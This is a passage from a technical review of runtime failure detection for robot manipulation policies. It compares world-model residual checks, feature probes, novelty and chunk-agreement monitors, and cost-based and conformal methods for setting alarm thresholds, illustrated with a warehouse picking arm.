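The evidence from real robots is better. On six tasks with a two-armed Unitree robot, success averaged 75.0% with FFDC and 61.7% with fixed 64-action chunks. The published figures are consistent with 20 trials per task, which would mean 90 successes with FFDC and 74 with fixed chunks. FFDC added only 2.3 seconds to the average completion time. Always replanning after 16 actions took twice as long as FFDC and succeeded 65.8% of the time. The check may matter more on a real robot because motors and objects depart from the plan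 more often than in simulation.

FFDC is useful but makes many mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared about 2,000 simulated runs with matching runs without the check. Where FFDC triggered a new plan, the matching run failed 77.8% of the time, and where it let the plan continue, the matching run failed 31.6% of the time. The AUC was 0.786. A needless replan takes only a second or two, so the picking arm could tolerate alarms of this quality over the bin, but they would be harder to justify if each one summoned a person.

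### When more than one outcome is normal

Measuring the distance from a single predicted future penalises every other outcome, including harmless ones. If the model predicts that the rubber ball will stop in the left corner of the tray and it stops in the right corner instead, the residual is large even though nothing has gone wrong.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, avoid this with a detector called FoMo-FD. Its world model learns from successful demonstrations to turn random noise into the latent state expected after four more actions, given the last four observations. During operation, FoMo-FD runs this process backwards. It starts with the latent state that the camera actually recorded and computes which noise would have produced it:

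r_t = ‖ε_t / σ‖²

Here ε_t is the recovered noise and σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. An ordinary outcome gives ordinary noise, even if it was one of several possible outcomes. An abnormal outcome tends to give noise far from the centre of the distribution, which makes r_t high.

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four surgery-like tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci research robot. Using the robot's wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. The distance between prediction and observation detected 19.7% of failures, with false alarms on 7.5% of successful runs. The spread across 16 of the model's predictions detected 4.1% of failures. FoMo-FD and the distance measure used the same world model, so the large difference between them came from how each scored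 the residual.

The position of the camera mattered almost as much. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, detection fell to 46.2%, and FoMo-FD missed all 40 insecure grasps of a needle or ring, 38 of which it caught with the wrist camera. A loose grip is hard to see in a wide view, so the warehouse should watch the gripper from close up.

The overall detection rate probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper. FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of these with the wrist camera, but 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally.

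A score that depends on recent images can also miss a scene that was wrong from the start. If an item is already hanging badly when the comparison begins, the model may correctly predict that it will keep hanging badly. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught 3 of 20 runs in which a needle started in an unfamiliar position, while a simpler score computed from each image separately caught 19. Using both scores raised overall detection with that camera to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

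### Whether the prediction follows the action

The comparison assumes that the model has predicted the results of the commanded actions. A video model may instead predict what usually happens next, which Hansen and Wang call action-marginalised hallucination. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes plausible world models from controllable ones, whose predictions change correctly when the action changes.

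In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,750 sequences of actions on 50 simulated tasks, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the gripper's path in each predicted video with its path in the simulator. The sequences were expert demonstrations, demonstrations with small changes, demonstrations replayed from a different starting state, actions from a trained policy, and other movements the robot could physically make.

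All six models followed actions less accurately when the actions departed from the demonstrations. Some videos broke down visually, while others showed the robot moving convincingly along the wrong path. The second failure is harder for a monitor to catch because the video looks normal. Training on a wider range of actions nearly halved the path error of Motus, the WAM behind FFDC, across the whole test and improved the other five models too.

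A robot in trouble is likely to issue unusual actions, so the reference prediction may be least accurate when monitoring matters most. The test does not measure how often this happens with FFDC, where the WAM generates the actions and the predicted future together. That future may match its actions better than one generated for actions from another source.

Liu and colleagues tested how much action information improves a monitor's alarms. They disturbed simulated runs by pushing or moving objects, pushing the robot, or briefly shifting its joints, then compared three versions of their monitor. They set each version's target false-alarm rate at 5% of successful runs. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance and left enough time for a repair to work. The normal version gave timely alarms on 77.9% of disturbed runs that would otherwise fail. The rate was 48.6% for a version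 that received only images and 37.9% for one whose world model was trained on randomly mismatched actions.

Removing the actions from FoMo-FD had a smaller effect, cutting detection from 95.6% to 83.4%. FoMo-FD's four tasks are short and narrow, so recent images probably reveal most of what should happen next. A foundation model that can do many things from the same scene needs the action more. The warehouse can check its own model by starting from one recorded scene, predicting the results of several different actions, and seeing whether each prediction best matches the action that produced it. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues' world model matched futures to actions correctly in 79.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

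### Detecting a failure without repairing it

FAVOR, a system from Qin and colleagues, keeps the WAM's predicted frames and compares one with the camera image after every four actions. Its verifier separated failed from successful LIBERO runs with an AUC of 0.992, one of the best detection results, but its improvement in success was among the smallest.

FAVOR also uses the predicted frame as a target for recovery. A small vision-language model takes the frame and the current image as input and generates a short command, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The WAM carries out the command and then returns to its original task. Because instructions have little effect on this WAM, FAVOR strengthens their influence on the video it generates next.

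FAVOR raised success on LIBERO from 97.85% to 98.10%, reducing failures from 86 to 76 over 4,000 runs. Replanning after the same alarms, without the corrective command, left 83 failures. There was much more room for improvement on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant where the WAM failed in about 465 of 1,698 runs, but FAVOR saved only about six of those and plain replanning saved none. Gains this small could be due to chance.

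One reason for the gap is timing. The AUC uses the highest score anywhere in a run, so flagging a dropped bottle after it hits the floor counts as much as flagging it earlier. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may peak only once the error is irreversible. In Liu and colleagues' tests, all 1,080 disturbed runs eventually set off an alarm, but only 77.9% did so in time. Severe disturbances were detected in time more often than light ones (82.0% against 71.2%), but at least one of the tested repairs could still work in only 42.1% of severe cases, compared with 90.4% of light ones.

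Computing a new plan also takes time, during which the robot keeps executing the old one. In the same experiments, 55.8% of disturbed runs succeeded if the new actions were ready instantly, 47.6% if they took 0.3 seconds, and 31.4% if they took one second. The last figure is lower than the 34.0% achieved by ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan.

A repair can also make a run fail that would have succeeded. In tests without deliberate disturbances, Liu and colleagues' full system raised success from 61.4% to 68.9%. It rescued 21.6% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.7% of those that would have succeeded. If the same rates held for the picking arm, repairs would rescue six or seven of its 30 failed picks and spoil about 26 of the 970 good ones, so failures would rise to about 50 a shift. At those rates, repairs reduce failures only if more than 11% of runs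 would fail without them.

The picking arm's real rates would differ, and responding to an alarm may be less likely to spoil a familiar pick than a long household task. Even so, if a robot already succeeds 97% of the time, its response to an alarm should disrupt the task very little. For the warehouse, a brief pause and a second look would be a better first step than an immediate change of plan.

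### Errors that the comparison catches late or misses

A residual appears only after the outcome differs from the prediction. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD's alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, or about 15 of the picking arm's steps. By then a bottle may have pushed a jar off the shelf. This kind of check cannot prevent a single irreversible action, and even a prompt alarm helps only if the arm can stop in time. Next to glass, the arm needs to check its clearance before it moves, and it should approach slowly enough to make several comparisons before contact.

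The comparison also depends on clear and current images. If the arm moves at 30 centimetres a second and its latest image is 0.2 seconds old, the gripper appears 6 centimetres behind its predicted position. The software should therefore compare each image with the prediction for the moment the camera took it. A frozen feed can be harder to notice. In Huang and colleagues' tests, FoMo-FD's wrist-camera score caught 9 of 10 frozen feeds, while plain prediction error caught 2. Checking directly that new frames are arriving would be simpler than either method.

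Blocked or shaken cameras cause more needless interventions. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the share of good runs with an unnecessary intervention rose from 4.8% to 6.1% with slight camera shake and to 7.4% when something briefly blocked part of the view. In runs with various harmless changes, training the monitor on examples of such changes reduced the rate of needless interventions from 14.8% to 6.5%.

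The comparison also misses stalled runs like those that Ruan and colleagues found, in which the model correctly predicts that little will move.

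## Watching the policy for signs of failure

Some robot models, such as a plain VLA or a Fast-WAM-type model, don't predict the future at run time. An engineer can still monitor the policy by reading values inside the network, checking whether successive action chunks agree, measuring how widely its possible actions vary, or having a second model judge progress from the camera images. Only some of these methods need recordings of failures, and most work less well on tasks they weren't trained on.

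### Probes on internal features

A probe is a small network that takes the internal values of a larger one as input. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a probe for VLAs after plotting the final-layer features of π0-FAST, a VLA, on ten long simulated tasks. Whenever the robot was failing, the features moved into the same region of the plot, regardless of the task.

At each call to the VLA, SAFE takes a summary e of these features. In its simpler version, a two-layer network g turns e into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results so far:

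s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Suppose the picking arm calls its model nine times during a normal pick, and each call adds 0.1 to the score, for a total of 0.9. If the arm misses the item on the third call and that call adds 0.8, the score is already 1.0. A second version of SAFE replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier calls.

Training SAFE requires both failed and successful runs, but only one label per run. The network learns to score every step of a failed run high and every step of a successful run low. Each call takes less than a millisecond.

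On tasks withheld from its training, the simpler version ranked failed runs above successful ones with an average AUC of 0.78 across four simulated settings. The best alternative, which measured distances to stored features, reached 0.74. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three of them withheld, no method exceeded 0.64. Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures on these more varied tasks had too little in common.

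VLA-TuG, a probe from November 2026, is meant to warn of a failure before it happens. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that steps recorded after a mistake teach a probe to recognise a run that has already failed instead of the signs that precede failure. They therefore labelled every step of a failed run as failing up to the moment it went wrong, and left the later steps out of training. On LIBERO-X, a large simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

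VLA-TuG averages the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA) separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then feeds them to a small recurrent network. This adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond call. Its developers used Google's Gemini model to find the time and type of each failure from video, at about one cent per failed run. Their released dataset holds 3,180 annotated episodes from two VLAs in simulation. They also recorded 399 runs of eight tasks on a real arm, of which 254 failed.

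Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failed runs in which an alarm came at or before the marked moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms raised at random at the start of runs would score 20%. The table gives the scores on unseen tasks, in percent. The method in the last column measures whether the current features are closer to those of failed or successful runs.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, simple | Feature distance |
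|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Long tasks, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 15.9 |
| Real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 | 19.6 |

VLA-TuG's reported improvement of up to 30% is its relative gain over recurrent SAFE on new skills, where the researchers withheld a whole type of behaviour, such as stacking objects. VLA-TuG came first in four of the six settings. On the real arm, it led by less than one point and its score was not far above random. Recurrent SAFE overtook it when the researchers moved the marked failure times one second later.

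VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose its fallback. On new skills, its top three predictions out of seven types included the correct one 56% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. On unseen real-robot tasks, its top prediction was correct 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. These predictions are not yet accurate enough for the warehouse to use in choosing fallbacks.

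A probe can also read a separate world model. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) detects failures on long tasks from the latent states of a world model that takes the robot's actions as input. In *FailureSpot* (2026), Ma, Liu and Zhu criticise both *Foresight* and SAFE for learning from the final outcome of each run without labels for when the failure began. A plain VLA would need an added world model to use *Foresight*'s method, but a robot that already runs one, like the picking arm, could reuse its latent states with little extra computation.

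### What VLA-TuG's error bounds cover

Podolinsky and colleagues also chose thresholds to meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. They ran 14 rounds of training, calibrating and testing the probe, and they report that the bounds held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of rounds, compared with at most 21% for baselines.

The 86% covers only the false-alarm target. With that target set at 15% of successful episodes, the method certified no threshold in seven of the 14 rounds. In the other seven, the false-alarm target held on unseen tasks six times. The early-detection target certified alongside it, also only 15%, held five times.

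The baseline methods always supply a threshold, so their figures include the rounds in which VLA-TuG's method declined to give one. One baseline also did slightly better than the quoted maximum, meeting the 15% false-alarm target in four of 14 rounds, or 29%. The comparison therefore exaggerates VLA-TuG's advantage. Refusing to certify a threshold is still useful, because an engineer then learns before deployment that the probe can't meet the requirement.

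At the 15% setting, the certified thresholds caught 27% of failures in time on unseen tasks and raised false alarms on 10% of successful episodes. At those rates, the warehouse would get a timely warning for about 8 of its 30 failing picks per shift and interrupt about 95 of the 970 good ones.

### Distance from the training data and agreement between chunks

Failed runs are expensive to collect and sometimes dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signals that don't require any.

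One is the distance between the VLA's current features and those it produces on its training data. Before deployment, an engineer passes the training data through the VLA once and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last-layer features for each position in the action chunk. At run time the score is

d = max [(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f is the current feature vector and the maximum runs over the positions. This squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the training data varies little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, a shift of 1 adds 100 to the score in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Many VLAs generate actions from random noise, which also affects the features, so the monitor uses the same noise every time.

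The other signal is disagreement between overlapping chunks. Many robots execute only part of a chunk before calling the model again, so the unused end of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one. The monitor averages the gap between the two planned gripper positions along each axis and divides it by the new plan's range of movement on that axis. An average gap of 3 cm along one axis gives a score of 1.5 if the arm is moving 2 cm to place a bottle beside a jar, but only 0.1 if it is making a 30 cm swing above the bin. The monitor smooths the result over time because a single change of plan is often harmless.

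The picking arm executes all 48 actions in each chunk, so it has no overlap to check. It would have to call its model earlier, perhaps after 36 actions, to leave 12 for comparison.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. In the real-robot tests, Seligmann and colleagues set the thresholds using 20 successful runs per task. The pass over the training data took about an hour, and the monitor then added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each call.

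VLA-FAIL was tested on two VLAs fine-tuned for six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. A perfect monitor scores 1. VLA-FAIL scored 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. Chunk disagreement worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. Feature distance was better at catching a robot that kept retrying a failed action or made a habitual movement unsuited to the scene.

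None of these tests withheld whole tasks, and distance from familiar data may be a poor guide to failure on new tasks. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, the feature-distance score had the best early detection on familiar skills, at 71.2%, but its early detection fell to 15.9% on new skills.

A policy often succeeds in an unfamiliar scene. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the camera angle, lighting, instruction, layout and other conditions in 1,400 simulated runs, and 751 still succeeded, so an alarm on every changed scene would have been false more than half the time. Their monitor classifies the change at the start, then estimates the risk of failure from the actions so far and a running average of internal features. After 60 actions, out of a maximum of 220, it had an AUC of 0.85 on withheld tasks, compared with 0.79 without the internal features. Like SAFE, it needs failed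 runs for training.

### Novelty combined with scattered actions

Another way to avoid false alarms when a situation is new but harmless is to check whether the policy's actions have also become uncertain. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, which combines the two signals, novelty and action uncertainty.

FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation. An engineer fixes a network with random weights, then trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on familiar observations. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations, so the error serves as the novelty score. For the actions, FIPER samples several chunks from the policy, groups similar ones and calculates the entropy

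H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If all 32 sampled chunks reach for the same side of a box, H is 0. If they split evenly among four directions, H is 2 bits. A new brand of tea might give the picking arm a high novelty score but a low entropy, and a monitor that required both to be high would let the arm continue.

FIPER needs only successful runs, but sampling many chunks takes time. Gu and colleagues found that generating ten chunks instead of one took 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST. Seligmann and colleagues tested FIPER's entropy score alone, with 32 samples, on recorded runs because it was too slow to run live. With π0.5, the score beat VLA-FAIL on a kitchen task (0.95 against 0.74) but did much worse on a drawer task (0.31 against 0.68).

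Novelty scores have performed less well when a policy must do many tasks. In the FAIL-Detect study, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors for single-task policies and found that random network distillation and logpZO performed best. LogpZO traces features back to the noise that would have generated them, much as FoMo-FD does with camera observations. Gu and colleagues adapted both methods to learn from successes and failures on several tasks. Average AUC fell from 0.75 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on unseen ones for random network distillation, from 0.80 to 0.71 for logpZO, and only from 0.81 to 0.78 for the simpler SAFE probe.

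### Judging progress from camera images

A robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, 37% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. If the picking arm takes shampoo instead of tea and sets it down neatly, its internal features and action chunks may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot ignores its instruction or confidently stops.

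*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presented Sentinel, an early system that covered such cases with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video. One part of Sentinel, called STAC, samples many action chunks and checks whether successive plans agree. The other part gives the vision-language model video of the robot and asks about the robot's progress. For the picking arm, the question might be whether the tea has moved closer to the shelf in the last ten seconds. The answer would be no if the arm had picked up the shampoo or had frozen. A comparison with the predicted future can miss a frozen arm.

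A pretrained vision-language model needs no recordings of the robot's failures and no access to the policy's internals. However, Ma and colleagues point out that querying such a model at every step takes a lot of computation, and that it can generally detect a failure only once the effects are visible. The warehouse could query the model about progress once per pick and use a faster monitor near the jars.

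There is less evidence on how Sentinel handles unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues tested STAC without the vision-language model, using ten samples per call. STAC's average AUC on unseen simulated tasks was 0.65.

### How early the alarms come

Many tests use a trajectory-level score, usually the highest value the monitor reached in a run. A monitor can do very well on these tests even if every alarm comes too late, which is also a weakness of FAVOR's AUC. Suppose the monitor's score stays at 0.1 until a second after a bottle slips, then rises to 0.9, while successful picks never exceed 0.3. If all failures followed this pattern, the AUC would be 1 even though no alarm came early enough to be useful.

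Differences in run length can inflate the score further. LIBERO ends a simulated run when the robot succeeds but lets failing runs continue to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds would separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest run.

Ma and colleagues examined 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot went off course and when it recovered, if it did. This let them calculate a timestamp-level AUC, which measures whether the monitor's score is higher while the robot is failing than while it is working normally. The table includes ActProbe, a small network that monitors the size and consistency of the VLA's actions.

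| Monitor | VLA and tasks | Trajectory AUC | Timestamp AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | π0-FAST, familiar | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| FailureSpot | π0-FAST, familiar | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| ActProbe | π0, unseen | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| SAFE, simple | π0, unseen | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| FailureSpot | π0, unseen | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Over whole runs, logpZO scores almost as well as FailureSpot, but it is much worse at identifying when the robot is failing. ActProbe slightly beats SAFE over whole runs, but its score on individual timestamps is close to chance.

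FailureSpot is a probe that learns in two stages. It first trains on rough labels derived from the policy's actions, which count large movements and disagreement between action chunks as signs of failure. People then mark failure times in the 15% of runs on familiar tasks where the probe is least certain. The rough labels alone gave a timestamp AUC of 0.71 for π0-FAST but only 0.34 for π0, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because a failing π0-FAST often swings about, while π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, so its chunks agree. FailureSpot also performed poorly on OpenVLA, with a trajectory AUC no higher than 0.56 on unseen tasks.

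In FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues treat the steps before a mistake as normal, arguing that labelling them as failures confuses the probe, whereas in VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues label those steps as failures. Each team's measure favours its own choice, because a high score two seconds before a mistake counts against a monitor in FailureSpot's timestamp AUC but counts as a success in VLA-TuG's early-detection measure. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot from its description because no code was public, and their version's early detection on unseen LIBERO-X tasks was only 20% to 26%.

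Early detection is the better measure for a robot that must stop before it touches glass. Ma and colleagues report that, at FailureSpot's most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure. But a few very early alarms could produce that average even if many others were late.

Marking when each failure began takes work, and the choice can be arbitrary if the robot can retry. Seligmann and colleagues instead record the fraction of the run that has passed when the first alarm comes, and count a missed failure as 1. They combine this with precision into a single timing score, where lower is better. In simulated tests with X-VLA, STAC had a nearly perfect precision-recall area of 1.00 but a timing score of 0.31. VLA-FAIL scored 0.94 and 0.18, so its warnings were somewhat less accurate but came earlier.

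Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment the failure begins. The warehouse should use a stricter rule, like the one in the CheckVLA tests, and count only alarms that leave enough time for the fallback to work.

The monitor also gets new internal features from the policy only when the policy runs. GR00T ran every 0.4 seconds in the LIBERO-X tests, while the picking arm's model runs every 3.2 seconds. Near the jars, the arm should either call its model more often or, during each chunk, compare new camera images with the predicted future.

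### Choosing a monitor

The choice of monitor depends mainly on what the builder has recorded and which parts of the model they can access. Setting a numerical threshold for any monitor requires some recorded runs.

| Monitor | Data needed | Access needed | Added computing | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal features | Successful and failed runs; marked failure times help with early warning | Internal features | Under 1 ms per call | Many recorded failures and changing tasks |
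| Probe on world-model latents | Runs labelled by final outcome | A world model's latent states | Running the world model, unless the robot already does | A world model is already in use |
| Distance from training data | The policy's training data | Internal features | A few milliseconds or less per call, after one pass over the data | No recorded failures and familiar tasks |
| Agreement between chunks | No failed runs | Planned actions, with overlapping chunks | Almost none with one sample | Closed model whose failures are erratic |
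| Novelty and action entropy | Successful runs | Observation features and repeated action samples | About 1.5 to 2.2 times the policy's computing time for ten samples | No recorded failures and time to spare |
| Vision-language model | None from the robot | Camera images and the instruction | A call to a large model | Wrong objects, stalled tasks and checks after each pick |

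## Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how high the monitor's score must go before the arm defers. The right threshold depends on how much a failure and an interruption each cost, so the warehouse should work out those figures first.

### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose the arm can either carry on or call a person. Let p be the probability that the pick fails if the arm carries on, L the loss from a failure, h the cost of a call, and q the probability that the pick fails even with the person in charge. Carrying on costs pL on average. Calling costs h + qL, because the warehouse pays for every call and still bears the person's failures. Calling is cheaper when pL > h + qL, and dividing by L gives the rule

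p > h/L + q

Suppose a failed pick costs the warehouse 40 dollars on average, calling a person costs 2 dollars in staff time and delay, and the person fails on 1% of picks. The arm should call when p, its predicted chance of failure, is above 2/40 + 0.01 = 0.06. A 10% chance of failure therefore justifies a call, even though the arm would succeed on nine out of ten such picks alone.

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters can refuse to name one it can't identify. C. K. Chow showed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) that the machine should refuse whenever its probability of error exceeds a fixed limit. If a correct reading carries no penalty, the limit is the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error, or h/L. Chow's rule has no q because it assigns the same penalty to every refusal, whatever happens to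 the character afterwards.

Later researchers took into account that people are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, which trains a model together with its rule for passing cases on, using both the right answers and the other decision-maker's record. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag devised a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

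For the picking arm, q should therefore depend on the item, and the arm should call when p − q exceeds h/L, or 0.05. If the arm would drop the slick refill pouch 30% of the time and a person would drop it 2% of the time, the difference is 0.28, so the arm should call. If the arm would lose the rubber ball 20% of the time and a person would lose it 18% of the time, the difference is only 0.02, so the arm should not call.

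### Irreversible failures and slower motion

The 40 dollars is an average. A carton dropped over the bin might cost 5 dollars, and a broken jar 400. With h and q unchanged, the arm should call above p = 0.41 over the bin and above p = 0.015 beside the glass. The bottle with a 2.3% chance of touching a jar would justify a call if every touch broke the jar, but a single threshold of 0.06 would let the arm go ahead. The threshold never drops below q, however large L becomes, because there is no point in calling someone more likely to fail than the arm.

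An irreversible action also removes the chance to step in later. Suppose the arm carries on, and a later check catches a share r of failing picks in time to call a person. Write c for the full cost of a call, h + qL, which is 2.40 dollars here. Carrying on now costs p[(1 − r)L + rc], so the arm should call at once only when

p > c / [(1 − r)L + rc]

If the later check catches 80% of failing picks, the threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.24. If the next movement is irreversible, r is zero and the threshold stays at 0.06. The formula leaves out the later check's false alarms, and including them would lower the threshold somewhat.

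Slowing down is a cheaper response to moderate risk than calling. Suppose it costs $0.20 in lost time and halves the chance of failure, p. The expected cost of a pick, in dollars, is then 0.20 + 20p at low speed, compared with 40p at full speed and 2.40 for a call. The arm should work at full speed when p is below 0.01, slow down when p is between 0.01 and 0.11, and call when p is above 0.11. Without the option of slowing down, it should call when p is above 0.06.

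### Why most alarms are false

Because failures are rare, even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the arm's failing picks in time and raises false alarms on 5% of the good ones. In a shift of 1,000 picks with 30 failures, it catches 27 failures and interrupts about 49 good picks. Only about 36% of those 76 alarms are correct.

The monitor still cuts the total cost from 1,200 dollars to about 300. The three missed failures cost 120 dollars and the calls about 181, including the picks on which the person fails. The table shows the effect of more false alarms if detection stays at 90%.

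| False alarms on good picks | Calls per shift | Justified calls | Cost per shift (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | – | 1,200 |
| 5% | 76 | 36% | 301 |
| 20% | 221 | 12% | 650 |
| 40% | 415 | 6.5% | 1,116 |

At a 40% false-alarm rate, 6.5% of the flagged picks would have failed, barely above the 6% at which a call is worth its cost, so nearly all the benefit is gone. Poor detection has a similar effect. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's certified thresholds caught 27% of failures in time, with a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a shift would cost about $1,130.

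A monitor can also stop being worthwhile when the robot improves. If only 3 picks in 1,000 failed, the monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would make about 53 calls to catch nearly all of those failures. The shift would cost 138 dollars with the monitor and 120 without it. The warehouse should therefore review the threshold after every major update to the arm's model.

The warehouse can compare two thresholds by their cost in dollars. One more percentage point of false alarms means 9.7 extra calls, which cost about 23 dollars. One more point of detection catches 0.3 more failures and saves about 11 dollars. Lowering the threshold therefore saves money only if detection rises by more than about two points for each extra point of false alarms. If several arms share one operator, calls queue and h goes up, so detection has to rise by even more.

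Applying the rule to a single pick requires its failure probability, p, and most monitors' scores are not probabilities. The warehouse could estimate p by grouping recorded picks with similar scores. If 12 of the 200 picks in a group failed, p is about 0.06 for that group. But with only 30 failures a shift, reliable estimates require data from many shifts. Many robot monitors use a method that needs only successful picks, which are plentiful.

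### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past scores so that a chosen error rate holds, provided new cases resemble the past ones. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, an engineer trains the monitor on one set of runs and sets its threshold on another, the calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains the method.

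Suppose the warehouse collects n successful picks, gives each a single score and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 picks and a target of 5%, k is 0.95 × 100, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

Suppose that the next good pick is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the runs, including the new one, carries no information, and that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top five, which happens 5% of the time. This argument works for any score, however badly the monitor performs, and exchangeability is its only major assumption.

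Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the formula puts the threshold beyond the highest score. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) used the 95th percentile of scores from ten successful runs as the threshold for a real robot that pushes a chair. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

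The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the warehouse might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that a second calibration set would give a different true rate. For independent runs without ties, the share of good picks that stay below the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 picks, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. The true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 1 in 40 chance of being above 10%, which would mean nearly 100 needless calls a shift.

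Collecting 999 successful picks, slightly more than one shift provides, would reduce the standard deviation of the actual false-alarm rate to 0.7 percentage points. The warehouse could also raise the threshold. Using the 98th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 95th would reduce the chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 5% from 44% to about 4%, but the monitor would miss more failures. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) recommends the same Beta calculation for deciding how much data to collect for an outlier alarm in a learned controller.

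*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* shows how large the spread can be. Its cable-handling monitor was meant to let 85% of normal runs pass without an alarm, with seven runs used to set each threshold and seven to test it. On average 87.9% passed, with a spread of 17 points either way across splits. The paper considers whether the two sets of runs came from different distributions, but suggests the small sample is the likely cause. The ranking argument supports this explanation, since it predicts an average of 87.5% and a standard deviation of 16 points from chance alone with seven runs in each set.

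### Checking at every step

The method so far assumes one score per pick, but a monitor usually produces a new score at every step or every call to the model. Suppose the picking arm checks once per chunk, nine times a pick, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, 37% of good picks, about 359 a shift, would set off at least one alarm. Scores from the same pick tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be lower but still well above 5%.

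Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) measured this effect in *The Importance of Being a Band*. They simulated random curves and built ranges meant to contain 90% of new ones. When they used 18 curves to set the range separately at each point, only 40.9% of new curves stayed inside it from start to finish. For a second kind of curve, which varied more independently from point to point, only 4.8% did. Some of the shortfall comes from estimating each range from so few curves.

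Their solution is to give each curve one score, its largest deviation anywhere. For a robot monitor, only high scores matter, so the score for a whole run is

R = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

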